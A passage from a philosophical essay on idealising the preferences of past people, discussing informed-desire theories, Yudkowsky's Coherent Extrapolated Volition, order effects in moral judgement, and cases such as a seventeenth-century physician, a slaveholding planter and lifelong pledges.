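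Sobel's critics mostly question how much the advisor needs to experience and how accurate he needs to be. According to Gwern's summary, Anton Tupa argues that a judge can know what a life is like without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell proposes that the advisor compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, since people rank flavours of ice cream without perfect precision. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on the premise that the advisor must never make a mistake, a standard no method of moral judgement could satisfy.

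Crazy88 and the co-author discuss a different repair, which they developed for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more. They imagine a parliament of versions of P, each developed from a different time or along a different path, who vote and bargain with each other. No member has to remember living every life, but none can compare them all either, so members may overrate what they happen to know. They think this problem could make the parliament fail as a *definition* of what is good for someone, while leaving it useful as a way of finding out.

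That distinction matters for idealisers, who need an answer good enough to act on, not a definition. Sobel's objection is also much weaker against narrow questions. To prefer rest to bleeding, the physician needs to know which patients get better, and he can learn that by counting. The objection would apply in full to the question of whether the physician would have been happier as a monk. When Sobel returned to the subject in 2009, he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of wellbeing available.

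### Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

Even an advisor who could compare every life might have become a different person by gaining that ability, and Rosati doubts that anyone has reason to defer to a mind so different from their own. How much people can take in, and what strikes them as important, depends on their memory, imagination and temperament. Making someone able to appreciate every fact would mean changing those traits, and the changed person might then want different things because of the new traits rather than the facts.

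The disputed assumption is that a person's beliefs and motives can be separated. Loeb explains the appeal of these theories by saying that we identify with our motives more than with our beliefs. We suppose that people with perfect knowledge would all believe the same things but still care about different things. So it seems that we could perfect someone's knowledge without changing their motives, and they would still be the same person in the sense that matters. Loeb still concludes that the theories are untenable.

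One reason to doubt the separation is that people value some things *because* they are ignorant. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these accounts remove help shape our capacity to value. The physician admires colleagues who enter a plague house not knowing whether they will come out alive. His advisor, who knows exactly which houses are safe, has no use for that kind of courage and may find it hard to see why the physician built his life around it.

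In Sobel's most extreme version of the worry, the advisor might think P better off dead. Someone with a perfect mind might see P's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and recoil from it even if it was perfectly good. Gwern dismisses this as attributing human weaknesses to an ideal advisor. But if we remove every human weakness from the advisor, it becomes harder to say why he speaks for P in particular, which was Rosati's complaint.

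Railton partly anticipated the problem. He asks the advisor to imagine being in P's place, but admits that the advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside his new desires. He compares this to using an instrument that disturbs what it measures, and says that we need a theory of the disturbance before we can trust the reading. A simpler reply, which Gwern attributes to a thesis by Beaulieu, is that people usually welcome how new information changes their desires. The physician would presumably be glad to learn that he had been killing people, however upsetting the news, because he would want to stop.

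Rosati's solution, as Sobel describes it, is to count only the desires a person would have under conditions which that person, when sober and aware, accepts as authoritative. The physician might well trust a version of himself who had watched ten thousand fevers run their course, but he might refuse to trust one who knew just as much about fevers and had lost his faith while learning it.

### Why start with improved desires at all

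In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raises a problem for subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person *because* the person desires them. It makes sense to check that your watch has a charged battery before relying on it, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If your watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Subjectivists hold that desires make things good, so Enoch asks why they improve the desires first.

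Subjectivists could answer that informed desires give more believable results, since nobody thinks that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch calls this an ad hoc patch. They could also point out that people do check the facts before they trust their own wants. Enoch replies that people do this because they tacitly believe in values that don't depend on anyone's wants, so the habit doesn't help subjectivists. He makes one concession, to philosophers who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer to replace it with something better. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, because several leading idealisers, including Railton, presented their theories that way.

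Sobel's main reply is that someone who is misinformed about an option wants, in one sense, the option as she falsely imagines it and not the actual one. He compares full information to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers might clear your palate between samples and change the order of the flavours, so that you react to the ice cream itself and not to another taste in your mouth, such as toothpaste. They can see why these precautions are sensible without knowing the answer in advance or believing that there is a flavour you ought to like.

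*Normative Reasons* offers another defence, by analogy with colour. Even if being red is a matter of looking red to people, we can still specify which viewing conditions count. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Zhuang (2025) argues that where people want something for its own sake, Railton's account either gives them no reason to heed their advisor or is circular. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends theories of this family with qualifications.

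People who idealise the wishes of the dead can answer Enoch's question of why we should idealise at all in a way that subjectivists cannot. They needn't claim that the physician's informed preference makes anything valuable. They are trying to find out what he cared about, which was settled before they started, and correcting his factual mistakes helps them get it right. This works well for bleeding, which the physician himself treated as a means to a cure, but it works only as long as the extra information reveals cares he already had. Once it gives him new ones, there is no longer a fact about the real physician for the idealiser to get right, and Enoch's question comes back.

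### Choosing among informed selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person has many possible informed selves, and that nothing clearly determines which one is right. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it, because he would see the change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards.

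The order in which a person learns things could also affect what they end up wanting. Suppose one physician begins with thousands of case histories and comes to care intensely about whoever is in front of him. Another begins with tables of deaths by parish and becomes a reformer who would leave half his patients untreated to find out what works. Each eventually reads what the other has read, so both have full information, but they may still disagree about how P should spend his afternoon.

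Carlsmith considers three ways to choose between such selves. The first is to use whichever idealisation procedure the facts favour, but the physician can learn from the facts only how many people each policy saves, not how to weigh people he will never meet against the patient who is begging for help. The second is to use whichever procedure the person actually favours, but people often have conflicting wishes about this as well, and they can be wrong about where a procedure will lead them. The third is to use the procedure that the person *would* favour after idealisation. That is circular, and a skilful brainwasher could easily produce someone who approves of the brainwashing.

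Railton offers some reasons for optimism in a footnote. We can often predict how one new belief would change someone's desires. A big change in belief could consist of many small ones, so if their order makes no difference, we could predict the person's desires step by step up to full information. He admits that this is "a big 'if'". Another reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Plenty of people are definitely bald, although nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. Similarly, the two informed physicians disagree about the afternoon, but they and nearly every other informed version of P would tell him to stop bleeding people with fevers. An idealiser can rely on that agreement without deciding which version is the real one.

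Carlsmith thinks that when a person's informed selves disagree, none of them has authority over the person unless the person grants it. This may be acceptable for the living, who can decide for themselves which of these imagined advisors to listen to. The physician can no longer decide, so somebody else has to choose his advisor for him.

### Facts that the physician had no words for

Lonnie would have understood at once if someone had told him he was dehydrated, but the physician would have to learn a good deal of biology before he could understand why his patients were ill. He also classifies illness differently from us. He regards fever as a disease in its own right, whereas a modern doctor regards it as a symptom that malaria, typhus and influenza share. So his advisor can't give a single answer to "what should I do for a fever?"

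The word "cure" causes more trouble, because it describes his aim. If he means that patients get out of bed and live, his informed preference is easy to state. If he means that their humours return to balance, he could not achieve his aim by any means, since there is no such balance. He probably meant both and never had to separate them. He would probably choose the living patient, but an idealiser who says so has decided which of the two meanings to keep. Railton touches on this when he suggests that fixing all of the advisor's beliefs might fix his desires, at least "given a choice of language". A living person's advisor can use that person's own language with some additions, but for someone who died in 1670 the idealiser supplies the language, normally a modern one.

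A trustee who idealises a preference also chooses which facts to add, because no trustee can add *all* of them. Suppose the physician left money to have the poor of his parish bled every spring. One trustee imagines telling him that bleeding doesn't cure fevers, and concludes that he would have wanted to pay for a nurse. A second adds that clean water prevents more illness than nurses cure, and spends the money on pipes. A third adds that the same sum would save far more people from malaria in a poorer country, and sends it abroad. All three tell the imaginary physician only true things, and each fact might well have moved a man who wanted sick people to recover. Yet they reach three different informed preferences, and each trustee could stop adding facts after reaching a preference he or she likes.

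Brandt's test of relevance doesn't settle which trustee is right, because the trustees can only guess which facts would have changed the physician's desire. The facts that come to mind most easily may be the ones that changed their own views.

A stricter rule would let the trustees supply only facts that contradict a belief on which the bequest depended. This would allow the fact that bleeding does not work, but it seems to exclude the malaria figures, since the physician may have chosen his parish only because he lived there. However, the trustees can apply the rule only if they know why he made the bequest. If he chose the parish because he thought its fevers were the worst in the world, the rule would allow the malaria figures too.

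## When further reflection changes the values themselves

The three trustees who disagreed about the physician's money had imagined only that he knew more facts. Someone idealising his preferences could also imagine him having time to think, hearing moral arguments or becoming kinder. Any of these might change what he cares about as well as how he pursues it.

Suppose again that he tries untested remedies on charity patients before offering them to paying ones. An idealiser could *correct his facts* by telling him which remedies are poisons. She could *improve his reasoning* by making him notice that he also claims to want every patient cured. She could *put a moral argument to him*, perhaps by asking which rule about testing he would choose if he didn't know whether he would fall ill as a merchant or a pauper. Or she could *change his character*, so that a pauper's pain upset him as much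 as a merchant's does.

Correcting his factual beliefs usually helps him apply the values he already has. Once he knows that a remedy is a poison, he will stop giving it to anyone, because he never wanted to poison people. Better reasoning also helps him apply his values when it shows him a quicker way to his goal or a consequence of his beliefs that he hadn't noticed. It helps less with a conflict like the one over charity patients, because he could also resolve that by caring less about the poor.

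Moral arguments are harder to classify. The question about the merchant and the pauper might persuade him because he already thought that people shouldn't write rules to suit themselves, in which case he has applied an old value to a case he had overlooked. But it might persuade him because the speaker is charming and he is tired, in which case an equally charming speaker could have persuaded him of the opposite. A rough check is whether the same argument would still persuade him in a letter from a man he dislikes.

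Changing his character looks most like replacing his values, but whether it does replace them depends on how he would have regarded the change. If he prays every night for more patience with the poor, making him more patient gives him what he asked for. If he thinks that pity makes a doctor weak, the same change turns him into a man he despises. So an idealiser can't tell from the kind of change alone whether she is extending his values or replacing them.

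### Fred and the two boxes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky combined all four changes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is probably the most explicit idealisation procedure anyone has proposed. In his view, a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want after certain improvements, and act where people's improved wishes agree.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has *decided* on box A, but that his *volition* is for box B. There are several ways to explain why giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. He would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other. He wanted the box with the diamond all along. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Only the last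 two explanations work for a dead donor, who can't be disappointed or look back.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of an AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Depending on chance events along the way, he might end up wanting any of several different AIs. The Fred of today might not recognise any of these later Freds, who would have rejected much of what his people believe.

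Even so, some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. An idealiser can be fairly sure of this without working out what Fred would want built instead.

### What the procedure changes

Four of the eight clauses in Yudkowsky's formula change the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, and these clauses correspond fairly closely to the four changes in the physician.

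If Fred *knew more*, he would know where the diamond is. If he *thought faster*, he would reach conclusions he now lacks the time or intelligence to reach. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

In the third clause, Yudkowsky imagines that we *were more the people we wished we were*. In his example, Fred decides to kill a man, supposedly because the man hurts others. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he just hates the man, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This change of character extends Fred's values because Fred himself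 wants it, but we could learn that only by looking inside his mind, which Yudkowsky admits humans can't do.

The fourth clause, *had grown up farther together*, brings in other people and their arguments. Nobody develops values alone, so the AI should predict how people would influence each other. It may ignore influences that people wouldn't think worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

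The remaining clauses tell the AI how to use the results:

- Where people's development could go several ways, the AI should leave their options open.
- It should consider how strongly and clearly people want something as well as how many want it. A firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish held by 60 per cent.
- It should include only those desires that people would want it to include.
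- It may rewrite the procedure, or replace it entirely, if that is what people would want.

A trustee could apply most of this to a single dead donor, except for weighing people's wishes against each other, which helps only when idealising the preferences of more than one person.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three difficulties with extrapolated wishes. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can forecast. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now, and how shaky the steps leading to it were.

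If the distance between your present wishes and your idealised ones is short, you would readily agree with the idealised wish once somebody explained it. If it is medium, you would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. If it is long, you would find the wish incomprehensible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay about how good the long-term future is likely to be, gives the example of trying to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy is important, which would probably fail.

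Correcting a person's factual beliefs can require a greater change in him than a moral argument does. The physician would need long study before he gave up his theory of the humours, but simply being asked whether he would let a colleague try an untested remedy on his own daughter might change how he treats charity patients the same day.

Yudkowsky thinks distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Ruling out a few outcomes takes less control over the future than bringing about a particular one, so he is willing to do it on weaker evidence.

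The rule seems to protect the conservationist. If her grandchildren have only a weak argument that a wiser version of her would want the forest cleared, they should leave it standing. But they could rephrase their plan as a prohibition, "don't let those animals suffer". One reply, based on Yudkowsky's reason for the rule, is that a ban on felling one forest rules out very little, whereas a ban on animal suffering rules out nearly every future with wild animals. The ban on suffering is in practice a demand for one particular kind of world, so it needs much better evidence.

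Yudkowsky considered the details tentative. Two days after writing the essay, he changed his view of his rules about how much influence an extrapolated wish should have. He now saw them as suggestions for a pleasant world to live in, which might or might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. He also warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### Where a human helper should stop

Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for human beings. In everyday life, he wrote, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and evolution has made them too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. A politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests should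 not be believed. Yudkowsky mentioned parents and children as a dangerous exception.

This is sensible advice about friends, but it relies on the friend being able to say no. When Fred is dead, his helper has to imagine both the explanation and Fred's reaction to it. She can make the imagined Fred agree more readily by giving him a better explanation or a more open mind, and she may not notice that she is doing so.

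It is also unclear how much explaining the rule allows. If the idealiser may only *tell* our physician that bleeding doesn't work, he will probably refuse to believe her, and she has to keep funding it. If she may imagine him watching van Helmont's trial and counting the funerals himself, he might agree at once. The second reading is more useful, and it is still cautious if she shows him only evidence he would have accepted. But it requires her to imagine weeks of his life, during which he would have thought about many other things too.

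### When the order of the arguments matters

An idealiser who uses more than one improvement has to put them in order. Yudkowsky points out that some orders are impossible. You can't start by asking what someone would mean by wisdom if they were wiser, because you would need to know what wisdom is before you could make them wiser. You can begin instead with improvements that don't require a definition of wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. You then ask the improved person what wisdom is, make them wiser by that definition, and ask again, keeping track of how much they have changed from the original person.

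Other orders are possible but lead to different places, as they might for the two physicians who read the same case histories and tables of deaths in opposite orders. Let v stand for a person's values, and write A(v) for the values they would have after hearing argument A. The result is *path dependent* if

B(A(v)) ≠ A(B(v)),

that is, if hearing A and then B leaves the person with different values from hearing B and then A.

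The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found evidence that this happens even to experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair of puzzles came from the well-known trolley problem, in which a runaway railway vehicle is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The percentages who gave both acts the same rating were:

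| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, to be consistent, but those who have just approved of the switch usually still won't approve of the push.

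The order also seemed to affect the principles that philosophers accepted. After the puzzles, participants considered the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. Endorsement was 70 per cent when the order of the puzzles in both of two pairs favoured treating similar cases differently, and 28 per cent when it favoured treating them alike in both. Among those with PhDs and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel interprets the results as showing that much of philosophers' skill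 lies in finding principles to justify judgements they have already made for other reasons.

Later results support the finding about cases better than the one about principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested a new sample of 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made this half wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. This time, though, order had no significant effect on philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59 per cent with Switch first and 62 per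 cent otherwise. The new questionnaire differed in several ways from the old one, so it is hard to say whether the original effect was a fluke or only appears in some circumstances.

The wording made an even bigger difference. Participants in the same study had to choose between saving a fixed number of people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32 per cent did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Some philosophers may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option a more reasonable choice, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results.

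Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of this kind in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. Across all the cases, the wording influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers seemed to do better on one puzzle, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Changing the wording from saving the swimmers to killing the fisherman had a significant effect only on laypeople. But that effect would not have been significant if they had corrected for testing five effects, so the philosophers' advantage is uncertain. Horvath (2022) later concluded that this sort of expertise is "largely a myth".

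These experiments measure answers that people gave within a minute or two, so they don't show where people would end up after years of reflection. Over that time, order might matter less, because people come across the same considerations repeatedly, or more, if an early answer decides which principle they adopt and they then apply that principle to later cases. Even in the experiments, order may not have affected most people's answers. If 54 per cent of philosophers treat the cases alike in one order and 73 per cent do in the other, at least 19 per cent would have answered differently had the order been reversed, but the rest might not have.

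An idealiser can therefore try several orders and keep only the conclusions she reaches in all of them. The danger is that she will instead keep whichever conclusion she likes. Yudkowsky saw the same temptation for the designers of an AI and called it gerrymandering. He would allow them about three attempts at a procedure, and thought anyone who wanted to look through sixteen should rethink the whole strategy. Such a limit is hard to enforce on a trustee, who can try many orders quickly and in private.

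### A sincere defender of slavery

The hardest test of how far an idealiser can rely on reflection is a past person whose values now seem abhorrent. Consider a cotton planter in South Carolina in the 1850s who owns sixty people and sincerely believes that slavery is right. Many planters defended slavery with claims that were false, and ours believes all of these:

- Black people are naturally incapable of running their own lives.
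- They feel pain and grief less than white people do.
- The people he owns are contented, and any who run away must be ill. (In 1851 a Louisiana physician, Samuel Cartwright, gave this supposed illness the name *drapetomania*.)
- If he freed them, they would starve or murder their former masters.
- God approves of the arrangement.

Correcting the first four beliefs requires only facts, although a planter who had spent his life among enslaved people already had plenty of evidence against them. The belief about God is different, because an idealiser who removes his religion settles a theological question for him and changes most of what he lives by. She might do better to leave his faith alone and imagine him talking to the many abolitionists who read the same Bible.

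What remains depends on the planter. If he thinks it is wrong to inflict misery on people just like him, and only the false beliefs stopped him from seeing that he was doing so, his informed preference is to free everyone, which is a clear case of extending his values. But another planter might agree with James Henry Hammond, who told the US Senate in 1858 that every society needs a class of people to do its menial work, which he called its "mud-sill". Hammond's argument does not depend on any of the claims on the list. An idealiser can dispute its factual premise by pointing to societies that hire people for such work and let them leave. The planter might then admit that he also enjoys being a master, or that he thinks it right for some people to command and others to obey.

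Better reasoning might change the planter's mind about slavery, since he would object violently if somebody enslaved his own children. But he could make his views consistent by deciding that he would deserve no better if he were weak enough to be captured. Someone making a moral argument might ask him to choose the laws of South Carolina as if he did not know whether he would be born a planter or a slave. He could accept the exercise and change his mind, or reply that he does know who he is and sees no reason to pretend otherwise.

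That leaves the planter's character. Fred's hatred did not count because Fred himself thought hatred was no reason to kill. If the planter believes that greed can't justify owning people, and his defence of slavery rests on greed, an idealiser can discount that defence for the same reason. If he is proud of his hardness, none of his own values gives her grounds to remove it, and a compassionate version of him would reflect someone else's values.

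Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, but that doesn't show that a past supporter of it would have changed his mind. Forethought notes that many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressured them, and that outward conformity often turns into sincere belief. Similarly, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. It would be rash to conclude that a Mormon of 1850 would have disapproved too if he had thought about it longer.

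Abolitionists raise a similar problem. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. If an idealiser is confident that enough reflection would have led such an abolitionist to accept these marriages, she needs evidence about him, just as she does about the planter.

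### Whether everyone would end up agreeing

Smith expected that fully rational people would all want the same things. If he is right, the planter's starting point doesn't matter, because with perfect reasoning he would come to want what everyone else wants. Smith argued that moral arguments often do produce agreement, and he counted slavery among the deep disagreements they had helped to end. The histories of British pressure and Mormon polygamy weaken this evidence, because they show that people can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with argument.

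The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an *ideally coherent Caligula*, a version of the Roman emperor whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, and his desires fit together perfectly. It is hard to see where his reasoning has gone wrong. Smith could reply that a fully rational person would see how arbitrary it is to value suffering, but Caligula can ask why valuing happiness is any less arbitrary. Sharon Street, who thinks that reasons depend on what each person values, accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She adds that he would be nothing like a real human being, and that his case shocks us partly because we imagine him with ordinary human feelings.

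Her point helps with real past people. The example of Caligula shows that facts and consistency can't *guarantee* agreement, but the planter probably loves his children, has friends and feels shame about some things. An idealiser can appeal to these, which isn't possible with Caligula. They might still not be enough, since plenty of affectionate fathers owned slaves.

Yudkowsky expects some agreement for a different reason. He thinks many disputes come from errors of fact, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatred tends to cancel out across humanity, because each side of a conflict hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi adds up. This argument is about what humanity wants as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular planter would change his mind. It also doesn't deal with indifference. Yudkowsky admits that if most people turned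 out not to care about fairness, they might approve a rule that let anyone create and torture conscious beings, since none of the voters would be the victims.

Forethought's essay is more pessimistic. It argues that people's present agreement about things like health and wealth is weak evidence that their values would converge with more reflection, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between them could grow as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

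The essay then suggests that if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it may seem so strange that people won't care about it when they discover it, or will avoid discovering it. If there is no such truth, and what is right depends on each person's idealised preferences, then to idealise them everyone must decide how far to trust their first intuitions over simpler theories, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from their present values. Forethought calls these choices *free parameters* and sees no reason why different people would make them in the same way. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted only to maximise happiness, might disagree about which experiences are best.

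But Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which it thinks is a very narrow target. Two utilitarians who disagree about which kind of bliss is best can both see that slavery is terrible. People can agree about what to stop long before they agree about what to build, as Fred's view of the paperclips suggests.

Someone idealising a single past person needs less agreement still. She has to judge whether most of the ways this planter could have learned and reflected would have led him to free the people he owned, but she doesn't have to show that the planter, the physician and a Sumerian priest would all want the same world. For some planters, most of those ways probably would have led there. For others, different routes would have led to different answers, so there is no single thing they would have wanted. Yudkowsky accepts that this could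 be true of humanity too. There may also have been planters who would have kept their slaves after hearing every argument, in any order.

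## How past people would want their own values to be extended

So far, the idealiser has chosen which facts and arguments the imagined person hears, but that person may have had views about this too. If a planter had learned that later readers were working out what he would have thought after hearing the abolitionists, he might have objected that he never asked anyone to improve his opinions. A *preference about idealisation*, or meta-preference, is a wish about how, how far and by whom one's values may be extended.

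People occasionally say how they want their values to be extended. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past* remembers a grandfather who said several times that he knew his grandchild had a life to lead and wouldn't always want to spend much time with him. The commenter saw little of him after starting work, and then he died. The grandfather presumably enjoyed the visits, but he had made clear that he didn't want them to be a burden. A grandchild who decided that he must really have wanted more visits would be overruling what he had said.

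### Following the person's own rule

Oesterheld proposes that we idealise other people's values in the way they would want us to, because we can then expect others to do the same with ours. What they would want may differ from what we would want for our own values. A trustee might like later generations to revise all her wishes in the light of the best science, but under Oesterheld's rule she still has to find out whether the seventeenth-century physician would have wanted his revised in the same way.

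The two rules can give different results even when nobody disputes the facts. Oesterheld notes that people often have different values about things near to them and things far away. Someone who favours legalising cannabis may still be uneasy if her daughter smokes it regularly. We could regard this difference as a bias that reflection should remove or as part of what she values, and Oesterheld warns that removing it may go against what many people would want. The physician's bequest to his own parish raises the same question. The trustee who sent the money abroad to fight malaria treated the physician's partiality as a mistake. We can't tell from the malaria figures whether the physician thought he had a special duty to his neighbours, and so would have objected, or was ashamed of caring so little about strangers, and so might have been grateful.

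Oesterheld concedes that his rule solves the problem only in theory, since it seems very hard to find out which procedures other people would approve. Unlike the distant agents he had in mind, past people left letters and wills, but these seldom cover how descendants should correct the writers' values.

The rule is also hard to follow honestly. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post about putting Oesterheld's ideas into practice, warns that people may not be following the rule they think they are. If so, they should expect others to copy the rule they actually follow. A trustee who always concludes that the dead would have wanted whatever suits her therefore has reason to expect others to interpret her values to suit themselves. The post suggests learning what a set of values requires by talking to people who hold it, which a trustee can't do with a dead physician.

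### Fixed wishes and wishes that defer to the truth

Some wishes show how the person would want them extended. "Attend mass every Sunday" is a *fixed* wish, because it requires the same thing whatever the facts turn out to be. "Give to whatever helps most" is a *deferential* wish, because the person has chosen a standard and what meets it depends on the facts. Anyone who makes a deferential wish has in effect asked others to correct their beliefs about what meets the standard.

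The wording of a wish doesn't always show which kind it is. Alex named play pumps in his vow, but he chose them because he thought they made the world a better place, so he was implicitly deferring to the facts. A woman whose father had invented the pump might have made the same vow for his sake, and learning how little water the pumps deliver might not have changed her mind.

Chen's own example is harder to classify. At 17, when being Catholic was the most important thing in his life, he was confirmed, and he took this to commit him to an hour at mass every Sunday for life. At 27 his relationship with the Church was more complicated, but he still attended 95 to 98 per cent of the time. He said he did so because he valued the company, the singing and the time to think about ethics, and because he wanted himself at 37 to take his commitments at 27 seriously.

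If the younger Chen went to mass because he believed God required it, his wish depended on a belief that might be false. If he also wanted to stay loyal to a community and a way of life, losing the belief would remove only part of his reason for going. One commenter guessed that the 17-year-old would be sympathetic and might tell his older self to stop going to mass once it was no longer good for him. Perhaps he would have, but this sounds more like a tolerant adult than a boy who has just promised something to God. People who think they have a duty don't usually think it ends when it stops benefiting them.

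Many wishes are partly fixed and partly deferential. People who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income for life to whichever organisations can best use it to help others. They can switch to a better charity without breaking the pledge, but they can't cut their giving to 2 per cent.

### Testing an old pledge

In the discussion of Chen's essay, a thirty-year-old who had taken that pledge suggested that he should break it at forty only if his thirty-year-old self would not have signed it had he understood what he will understand at forty. It wouldn't be enough that he would refuse to sign it at forty. He thought his earlier selves' wishes were generally just evidence about what to do, but he made an exception for pledges. When he signed, he knew he might be binding someone with different values, and he accepted that.

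Alex would, in effect, be looking for his younger self's informed preference. This gives a sensible answer in his case, since it releases him from the play pumps vow.

But hindsight can release people from their commitments too easily. An insurer wouldn't have sold a policy on a house it knew would burn down, yet it still has to pay. Similarly, if the forty-year-old has earned less than he expected, his younger self might not have signed had he known. But a lifelong pledge is partly meant to hold in bad years, so he can't use every bad year as an excuse. When he imagines his younger self knowing more, he has to leave out the risks he meant to accept when he signed. Alex can still use the report on play pumps, because he never meant to accept a lifelong risk of doing harm.

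Another problem is that the younger man might have signed a different pledge, such as one with an exemption for years out of work. Asking only whether he would have signed the original means keeping all of it or none of it. It is fairer to him to ask what he would have signed instead, but that also gives his older self a chance to write the pledge he now prefers.

The word "understands" is the easiest part of the test to misuse. The forty-year-old may say he now understands that family matters more than strangers, when his values have changed rather than his knowledge. He can check this by asking whether his younger self would have accepted the statement as information. The younger man would have accepted "The wells you paid for ran dry", but not "You'll see that strangers matter less", because he signed the pledge partly to guard against coming to think so.

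### When the person would call it corruption

Suppose the devout seventeen-year-old who hopes that something will stop her losing her faith vows to bring up her children as believers, but at thirty she is an atheist. The older woman says she now knows that there is no God. The girl would disagree, and say that her older self stopped praying, made some clever friends and gradually lost the ability to see what had once been obvious. To apply the pledge test, we have to decide which of them is right about religion.

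Believers differ in how far they want their faith to depend on the facts. St Paul told the Corinthians that if Christ had not risen, their faith was useless. Someone who agrees with Paul has made her faith conditional on a historical event, and would presumably want to know if it never happened. Dostoevsky, by contrast, wrote in a letter of 1854 that if somebody proved to him that Christ was outside the truth, he would rather remain with Christ than with the truth. In the same letter he called himself a child of unbelief and doubt, so he knew what doubt was like. An idealiser who concludes that Dostoevsky would have wanted to abandon Christianity had he been convinced it was false is ignoring what he said about that possibility.

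But his preference applies only to his faith. If he had left money to a monastery that later burned down, we could still take the fire into account.

Many believers probably want both to believe the truth and to stay faithful. While they believe, they don't expect to have to choose between the two, so they have no reason to rank them. An idealiser might look at how the girl judged other people's religions. If she thought a Hindu should give up his gods when shown evidence against them, she accepted a principle that could also apply to her. She might answer that the principle was only meant for false religions, but that assumes her own is true, which is the point in dispute.

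### The Russian who asked to be held to his ideals

Parfit describes a young Russian who plans to give land to the peasants and leaves unusually clear instructions by making his wife promise never to let his older self reverse the decision. Patients sometimes try to do something similar with advance directives, which set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

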